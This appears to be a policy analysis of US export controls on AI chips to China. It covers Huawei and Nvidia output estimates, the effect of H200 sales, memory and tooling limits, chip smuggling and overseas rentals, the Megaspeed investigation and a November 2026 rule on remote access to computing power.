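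The methods differ too. The Institute for Progress based its estimate on China's capacity to make advanced processor dies and memory. McGuire took the high end of public estimates for 2025, assumed further growth, and doubled everything for his high case. Epoch AI calculated how many chips Huawei could build with each source of memory available to it. Epoch AI put Nvidia's output at 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Even at the extremes of its uncertainty ranges, Huawei's share would reach only 6%.

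Sales data suggest the lower estimates were too low. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). If it shipped as many in the second half, it would pass McGuire's median case.

Forecasts for 2025 were too low. The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, but IDC counted more than 300,000 from Huawei in the first six months alone. Epoch estimates 800,000 for the whole year, a figure McGuire had described as twice the highest public estimate. Some of those chips contained processors that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through a front company, so sales were a poor guide to what Chinese factories could make.

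Huawei's plans have apparently grown as well. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported in 2025 that Huawei would supply about 1.6 million dies in 2026. At two dies a chip, that is 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch's later estimate.

People who called Huawei weak underestimated how much it would sell, which helps Huang's argument. But even in McGuire's high case, Huawei would produce about one-eighteenth as much computing power as Epoch expects Nvidia to produce.

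### How much computing power China has

China's existing computing power is harder to estimate than its yearly output. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence in a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Aqib Zakaria, who made the estimate, added up four sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
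| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Legally imported chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

His estimate predates the H200 deliveries. In a companion ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino estimated how much computing power Chinese developers would need for their models and also reached about 2.8 million. The match adds only limited support, because Corvino described his method as less precise and more dependent on guesswork.

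Other totals are lower. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* implies about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a Chinese industry conference's figure of 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision in June 2025, which equals about 800,000 H100s. That figure is earlier than the others and may leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle in.

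### What 100,000 or 600,000 H200s would add

The table uses Epoch's production estimates to convert the roughly 100,000 H200s that Nvidia sold to China in the October quarter and the 600,000 reportedly in Hong Kong. Epoch assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI computing power, which puts the output of all Chinese chipmakers at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

| | 100,000 H200s | 600,000 H200s |
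|---|---|---|
| 910Cs with the same rated speed | 132,000 | 790,000 |
| 910Cs with the same memory bandwidth | 150,000 | 900,000 |
| 910Cs, using DeepSeek's 60% result | 167,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 950DTs with the same rated speed | 198,000 | 1,190,000 |
| Share of China's 2026 output | 9% | 55% |
| Share of Nvidia's 2026 output | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Share of ChinaTalk's total for China | 4% | 21% |

H200 sales that are minor for Nvidia are large for China. At the October quarter's pace, China would import 360,000 to 480,000 H200s in a year, equal to between a third and nearly half of what it makes for itself. Deliveries would have to continue for several years to make much difference, since one quarter's worth has little effect.

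The 55% figure depends heavily on Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output. The 600,000 chips would equal 47% of Huawei's production in McGuire's high case and 95% in his median case, and would exceed Huawei's production on the Institute for Progress's figures.

Opponents of sales have also used baselines that make the H200's effect look larger. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that the 890,000 chips allowed under the US volume cap would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline below about 360,000 H100-equivalents. The same chips would add about 32% to ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million.

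Concentrating the chips in one company would have a greater effect on its models. According to IAPS, 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as Colossus 2 had in March 2026, and 100,000 could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month. But the approvals that EconoTimes listed allowed no buyer more than 75,000 chips from Nvidia. A company that received all 75,000 would gain slightly less rated computing power than Huawei already has at Horinger.

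The most serious warnings are based on much larger sales than Nvidia had made by late October, when the total was at most about 165,000 H200s. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China an amount of computing power that it could not make by itself in a year until 2028 or 2029. The IFP analysis estimated that the US would have 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China if no chips crossed the border, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if Washington set no limit on H200 sales.

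A shipment of 600,000 H200s would have a smaller effect. According to Epoch's figures, Nvidia produces about 21 times as much computing power as all Chinese chipmakers combined. If those H200s went to China, Nvidia's remaining chips would have about 13 times the computing power of China's new supply. That would be a loss for anyone who wants the widest possible gap, but the United States would still be far ahead.

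The Institute for Progress estimated in December 2025 that Chinese companies could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more money. That estimate compared H200s with Blackwell chips. Nvidia has since begun selling Rubin in volume, so the extra cost is probably higher now.

### Sales of Chinese chips

If withholding Nvidia's chips helps China's chipmakers, it should show in their sales. IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 cover AI chips for data centres. The chip counts for the four smaller companies are calculated from their rounded market shares.

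| Supplier | Market share | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |

Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% from a year earlier, while nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks sold more. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that domestic companies had more than half the market. That is consistent with IDC's figures if the smaller Chinese suppliers account for at least another 3%.

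Nvidia's 678,000 chips are hard to explain, because the company delivered almost no licensed H200s or H20s in those six months. IDC did not say which products it had counted or whether they included the banned B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). The total may include workstation cards that need no licence, or smuggled chips. Huang evidently defined the market more narrowly when he claimed that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero.

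In the autumn of 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's half-year count puts Nvidia ahead, but Xu may have been describing a later period or a different measure. Huawei acknowledged that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect. Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of rated computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which attributes the change to the pause in H20 exports.

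Counting chips also overstates the importance of some smaller suppliers. ChinaTalk estimates that the average T-Head chip has 15% of an H100's speed and the average Cambricon chip 26%. If those averages still held in 2026, Cambricon supplied more computing power than T-Head despite selling fewer chips.

The sales figures support Huang's claim that Chinese companies gain when Nvidia is absent, but Huawei replaced at most about half of Nvidia's lost shipments. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while shipments of Huawei's Ascend chips rose by at most 270,000.

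Huang's side has a better argument on revenue. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. Nvidia's Hopper sales would come to $9.6 billion a year at their October pace, and they could take a large part of Huawei's business if Huawei had enough chips to serve the same buyers.

### Memory and chipmaking tools

Huawei's main limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it abroad before US controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up that stockpile in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. Epoch's estimate of where Huawei gets memory for its 1.5 million chips shows how little comes from Chinese HBM:

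| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that is probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The smuggling figures are very uncertain. Epoch inferred them partly from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

The H200 would bring China more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which it is short of. At 141 gigabytes a chip, 600,000 H200s contain about 85 million gigabytes of HBM. The 240,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM contain about 23 million, if Huawei uses the 96-gigabyte version as Epoch expects. The US bans exports of the H200's type of memory to China when it is sold on its own, but a licence for the H200 allows the same memory to be exported as part of the chip.

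The factories that make the processors are a less immediate problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer is a silicon disc that a factory cuts into dies. Huawei needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend dies, so SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck.

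The chipmaking tools available to China limit the quality of its chips more than the quantity. Without the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Rubin. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this two-to-one lead until 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of circuits, but does not expect to do so in an Ascend chip until 2030, about two years after Nvidia.

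These limits weaken the claim that selling H200s would hold Huawei back, because a company short of memory can sell every chip it makes whether or not Chinese buyers can get H200s. The H200s that Chinese companies had ordered by December 2025 had nearly twice the computing power that Epoch's figures imply for all the chips made by Chinese chipmakers in 2026. Even if a quarter of those orders were precautionary, the shortage would still be large.

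The memory shortage may not last. CXMT is expanding, and SemiAnalysis expects it to start 100,000 wafers of HBM a month by 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch expects that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, will produce about 1 million H100-equivalents that year, or 1% of Nvidia's output. In Epoch's most optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei produces 12 million to 18 million. As supply grows, Huawei will need more customers, and H200s could then take sales from it. But the H200 will be old by then, and buyers may prefer a newer Ascend.

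A ban on H200s gives Huawei more customers, while restrictions on HBM and lithography machines stop it from serving them. Huang's warning that controls help Huawei therefore applies mainly to the ban on finished chips. If Washington kept that ban but let Chinese companies buy HBM freely, Huawei could gain both the extra customers and the memory it needs to supply them.

### Training on Chinese chips

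A shortage of Nvidia's products could help Huawei most with software. Chinese labs that have to use Huawei's Ascend chips help it find and fix faults in CANN, its alternative to Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make Ascend chips perform better than their specifications suggest, though it says CANN is still years behind CUDA.

Huawei has made switching easier. It has published many of CANN's components so that outside developers can modify them, and it is connecting Ascend to PyTorch, a tool many AI researchers use. The Ascend 950 also supports the programming style CUDA is built on, though this takes up scarce space on the chip.

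Chinese developers have moved further toward using Chinese chips for running models than for training them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reported that Chinese chips already ran popular models and were beginning to power training. ChoZan's *Huawei AI Chips* says that iFlytek, SenseTime and China Mobile train models on Huawei's Ascend chips, and that DeepSeek runs its R1 and V4 models on them. ChoZan is a marketing consultancy and gives little detail on how much of the work the chips do.

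Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, makes the most ambitious claim, that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If those were 910Cs, their combined rated speed would equal that of about 38,000 H200s. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's technical plausibility as a question to investigate. Even if the claim is true, the model's size does not show how well it performs or how much longer it took to train than it would have on Nvidia chips.

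DeepSeek had a worse experience when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. It could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. That failure is fairly old, and Huawei has since released new chips and software. But as late as July 2026, Li still found Nvidia dominant in training the most advanced models.

The Chinese newspaper Securities Times reported that chips like the H100 and H200 were still better suited to work involving a lot of training, according to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, an analysis of the Chinese debate. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", and predicts that developers will keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them.

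The evidence partly supports both sides. Developers have not abandoned CUDA, so Nvidia has kept much of the influence that Huang says it is losing. But developers now also maintain software for a second kind of chip, which makes a complete switch easier later. The largest buyers were still ordering Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro cards in October 2026, so scarcity has led them to use both kinds of chip so far.

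### US controls and Beijing's industrial policy

China was already trying to replace foreign chips before the US controls began, so Huawei's growth since 2025 does not by itself show that the controls caused it. Huawei first released CANN in 2018, four years before Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's A100, and its first Ascend 910 chips were in production by 2020.

China's industrial policy had little effect on the market before the controls began, and most Chinese buyers still preferred Nvidia's chips. Huawei's later gains therefore probably did not come from policy alone. The controls gave private companies their own reason to support a Chinese supplier, because they could no longer count on Nvidia.

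After July 2025 the two governments' policies become difficult to separate:

| Period | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | Blocked H20 sales | Promoted Chinese chips |
| August to December 2025 | Licensed some H20s | Discouraged H20 purchases |
| January to June 2026 | Allowed H200 licences case by case | Blocked or delayed most H200 imports |
| July to October 2026 | Kept H200 licensing in place | Admitted limited numbers |

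Only the first period comes close to isolating the effect of a US ban, and it lasted about three months. Most of the growth in Huawei's half-year sales, from more than 300,000 chips to 572,000, came while Washington was willing to license an Nvidia chip and Beijing was telling companies not to buy it. *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (China Money Network, 2026) cites both US restrictions and China's promotion of local chips, and *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) attributes Nvidia's decline to geopolitics and Beijing's push for self-reliance.

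Beijing's behaviour supports the argument that it would protect Chinese chipmakers whatever Washington did. Tom's Hardware reported that officials were pushing for domestic suppliers to meet up to 80% of demand. The IFP analysis predicted that such rules would guarantee customers for Huawei even if H200s were available.

But Washington never offered China the best US chips during this period. Beijing turned away the H20 but later let in some of the faster H200s, so it might have let in far more Blackwell chips if offered them. US controls may therefore have made Beijing's policy easier to carry out, because the chips it turned away were not the best available.

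DeepSeek's failed training run is useful evidence because the company had an alternative to Huawei's chips. It already owned Nvidia Hopper chips and could rent Blackwells, according to the IFP analysis, yet the Chinese government still made it work with Huawei, which meant helping to improve Huawei's software. DeepSeek's experience may not apply to smaller developers, which have fewer engineers to spare for a second platform.

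IDC's figures for the second half of 2026 will be another test of whether H200 deliveries, which began in August, held Huawei back. If Huawei's sales kept rising after that, the deliveries probably did not. This will be weak evidence, because Nvidia sold only about 100,000 H200s in the October quarter, while Huawei was already selling almost three times as many chips every three months.

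## Smuggling, overseas data centres and the November 16 rule

Since Nvidia's halt, Chinese companies still get computing power through remote access, in which they rent chips that stay in a data centre abroad, and diversion, in which chips go to a buyer or country that US rules do not allow. Available estimates suggest that these two routes together provide several times as much computing power as licensed H200s did.

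On 16 November, the day before Kress announced the halt, the US government issued a rule aimed at smuggling and overseas data centres. It followed a public dispute in Trump's cabinet over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

### Why Chinese companies could rent chips they could not buy

In January 2009 BIS concluded that its export rules did not cover the sale of computing power over a network, and confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre outside China could therefore rent Chinese customers the use of chips that Nvidia could not ship to them.

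Companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they are located, have needed a licence to buy advanced chips since 17 November 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Alibaba would have needed a licence to put its own Blackwell servers in a Malaysian data centre, but it could rent identical servers from a Malaysian company without one.

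Renting also gave Chinese companies access to better chips than the H200, including the Blackwell chips that Trump refuses to let Nvidia sell them. Renting has one advantage over sales for Washington, because an operator can cut off a tenant but Nvidia cannot take back a chip it has sold. But a tenant that has finished training a model can copy the weights and keep using them after the rental ends.

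### How large the two routes are

BIS did not say how much computing power was involved when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The most detailed estimate is Aqib Zakaria's for ChinaTalk, which added up China's computing power by source. The table compares his figures with the H200s Nvidia had sold to China by late October and those reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, counting each H200 as one H100-equivalent.

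| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Multiple of licensed H200 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s sold by late October 2026 | up to 165,000 | 1 |
| H200s reportedly in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 3.6 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 (193,500 to 1,345,000) | 2.7 (1.2 to 8.2) |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 (600,000 to 1,800,000) | 6.2 (3.6 to 10.9) |

Even the low ends of Zakaria's ranges exceed the licensed sales. The comparison favours the other two routes somewhat, because his figures cover chips accumulated over several years, while most of the H200s arrived within about three months. If deliveries had continued at the October quarter's pace, H200s would still have taken more than two years to match the rented chips.

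The split between renting and smuggling is less certain than the total, because Nick Corvino's separate estimate for ChinaTalk supports only the total. IDC's sales data don't help much with the split either, since the firm did not say which Nvidia products it counted.

Smuggling chips into China and renting them in overseas data centres were both getting harder before the November 16 rule. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's cloud partners abroad faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a B300 rack had risen to $2.8 million. A high price suggests that smuggled chips are scarce compared with demand, but it is weak evidence of how many get through.

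### What Megaspeed bought and what investigators allege

Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips, according to *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT*, an Associated Press report by Catalini and Rugaber. That is more than Nvidia's H200 sales to all of China in the first nine months of its fiscal year, which were at most $3.3 billion. At an assumed price of $40,000 per chip, including its share of a server, $4 billion would buy 100,000 chips.

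A headline on the page of The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* gives a larger figure. According to the headline, Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, led to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. The two figures may not conflict, since the larger one is not limited to Megaspeed's purchases.

Neither figure measures diversion. Megaspeed could legally buy Nvidia chips for a data centre outside China and rent them to Chinese companies. The main accusation against it is that it sent restricted chips into China without a licence, which would break US rules.

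The Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation of Megaspeed in a joint statement on 16 November (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). The investigation began in 2024, after Commerce noticed "suspicious activity" while monitoring for possible diversion. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

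*Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that the departments promised to prosecute Megaspeed "for any criminal conduct that may have occurred". The statement confirms a serious investigation, but it leaves open whether there was a crime and does not establish that Megaspeed sent chips to China.

Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025, into possible false declarations about server purchases. Police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences in connection with those declarations, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Singapore has barred her from returning and is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

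Singapore's government stressed that its investigation of her was not about espionage. Two sources told Reuters that US intelligence agencies were still trying to determine her relationship with China's Ministry of State Security. They said the evidence so far suggested she had shared information rather than worked as a trained spy. Reuters could not verify media reports of espionage, and Beijing rejects them.

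Megaspeed says that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and that Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025. Catalini and Rugaber report that the company said in December 2025 there was "no evidence" it had illicitly exported chips to China. Nvidia did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the joint statement. According to the government, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about 17 months before the scandal over Jensen Huang.

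Nvidia has also been accused of interfering with the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed. The New York Times reported that Commerce halted the investigation after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). A person familiar with the investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened. The transfer to the Justice Department could explain why Commerce stopped investigating, but it does not settle whether Nvidia tried to stop the investigation. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of the investigation.

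### The new limit on renting to Chinese companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the 16 November rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. BIS published it in the Federal Register on 19 November, the day it came into force, and will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

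The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the sender knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, or to companies with an ultimate parent in one of those places. BIS will review applications case by case. Chip exporters and data centres must check who their customers are and who owns them, directly or indirectly.

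The threshold for "significant" is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It applies to a single data centre or to several that are networked to share work as a unit. The table shows how few chips are needed to reach the threshold.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
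|---|---|---|
| H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 334 |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | about 86 |

About 760 H200s would fill 95 eight-chip servers, which would use roughly one megawatt. That many chips is about 1% of the 75,000 Nvidia chips that the US government licensed Alibaba to buy. They are too few to compete in training the largest models, but useful for running one. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates that 100,000 H200s could serve more than 800 million people a month. At that rate, 760 could serve about six million.

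The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If they were bought for other customers, the data centre's owner or operator needs a licence before renting more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies. Owners and operators who were already doing so before publication have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they will "face future export restrictions".

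BIS wrote the rule to control the supply and use of the chips. It did not declare that renting out computing power is an export, because that would have overturned its 2009 opinion. A data centre that ignores the deadline therefore risks losing access to new chips, which matters most to companies that need to keep buying from Nvidia.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. ByteDance could therefore rent chips abroad to select videos without needing the new licence, but it would need one to train a chatbot above the threshold. The same chips can do both jobs, so a data centre operator would need to know what its tenant was running.

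### The five countries and the threat of penalties

A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, posts both held by Marco Rubio.

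Companies based in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from this requirement if the exporter meets reporting conditions. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. An American company could send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian company would need, but it would still face the limit on renting to Chinese customers.

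BIS also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may restrict imports from them, require more licences for chips or lower their status in the US export control system. It can add foreign companies and individuals that take part in evasion to the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving US exports.

Chip factories must presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips unless the designer qualifies for an exception, and the new rule narrows the exceptions. In the same rule, BIS formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that was never enforced.

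### Bessent, Lutnick and the authorship of the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of Lutnick's Commerce Department, normally writes export controls. However, its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the National Security Council and Bessent's Treasury Department wrote the rule. This gave the Treasury both credit for the rule and responsibility for its consequences.

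Bessent had criticised Commerce on CNBC three days earlier, on 13 November. He said the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US trade representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list, but "Commerce has the pen".

The two men had reportedly already clashed in private. According to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, Bessent asked Lutnick at a White House Situation Room meeting on 5 November why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and Lutnick said he would look into it. A Commerce spokesperson said no such conversation took place.

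The Commerce Department's record fits Bessent's complaint, and its denial of the meeting does not settle whether the complaint is true. Curi and Caputo found from the Federal Register that Commerce had not added any company to the Entity List in more than a year. Commerce leads the committee that makes these decisions, but State, Defense and Energy are also members, so Lutnick may not have been the only obstacle.

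Trump told Lutnick three times to pursue more limits on chip exports, and Lutnick resisted, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. Lutnick reportedly feared a trade war, and he had grounds for concern, because the administration had shelved an earlier expansion of the Entity List after China threatened to retaliate.

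On 16 November, Trump described the dispute as a disagreement about China itself. He said that one adviser "wants to be friendly with China" and the other "wants to have a blowup with China", and that he understood both sides and would make a decision. His statement is hard to reconcile with the Post's report that he had already given Lutnick instructions three times. Commerce also announced the new rule on 16 November.

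His description also leaves out the question of whether Megaspeed broke existing law, which does not depend on how friendly Washington wants to be. If it did, acting against it would be enforcement rather than a new restriction. The early response to the rule suggests that a breakdown in relations was not inevitable. Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November, but Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen the next day.

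### Supporters and critics of the rule

People who want to keep American AI chips from China, such as Chris McGuire, have good reason to favour limits on renting, because a ban on sales achieves less if Chinese companies can rent better chips elsewhere. The new rule still allows rentals below the threshold, and BIS can approve larger ones case by case.

Supporters may also prefer a law, because a later administration could withdraw the rule. A bill on remote access had already passed the House, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026), and negotiators have added limits on remote access to the AI OVERWATCH Act.

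The most immediate concern for data centre operators is legal risk. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia told customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across linked sites. The firm also calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data centre projects "significant but contestable". Those claims matter because operators had relied on BIS's view that its rules did not cover renting out computing power.

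Singapore's government was reviewing the rule on 17 November and had agreed to continue talks with Washington about Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Singapore and the other four countries can object that the licence requirement applies to local companies with no Chinese customers. The American answer is that diverted chips are hard to trace, so the government needs to examine the buyer before the chips leave.

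### What the rule could change

If the rule cut the computing power that Chinese companies rent by a tenth, they would lose about 103,000 H100-equivalents by Zakaria's estimate. That is about as much as they gained from licensed H200s in the October quarter. A 60% cut would equal the computing power of all the H200s reportedly in Hong Kong.

The effect depends on how many licences BIS grants and how well data centres identify their customers. Limits on renting could also make smuggling more profitable, since companies that lose access to rented chips would be willing to pay more for smuggled ones. The licence requirement for the five countries is meant to make smuggling harder, but it gives BIS many more applications to review and buyers to check.

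Fewer rentals would also put pressure on Beijing, because renting abroad has softened its limits on H200 imports. If Chinese developers lose much of their rented capacity after 17 February, Beijing will have to choose between letting in more H200s and accepting a worse shortage while Huawei expands. If China issued more import permits soon after the deadline, that would suggest the rule was working, but it could also revive the H200 sales that Nvidia has stopped.
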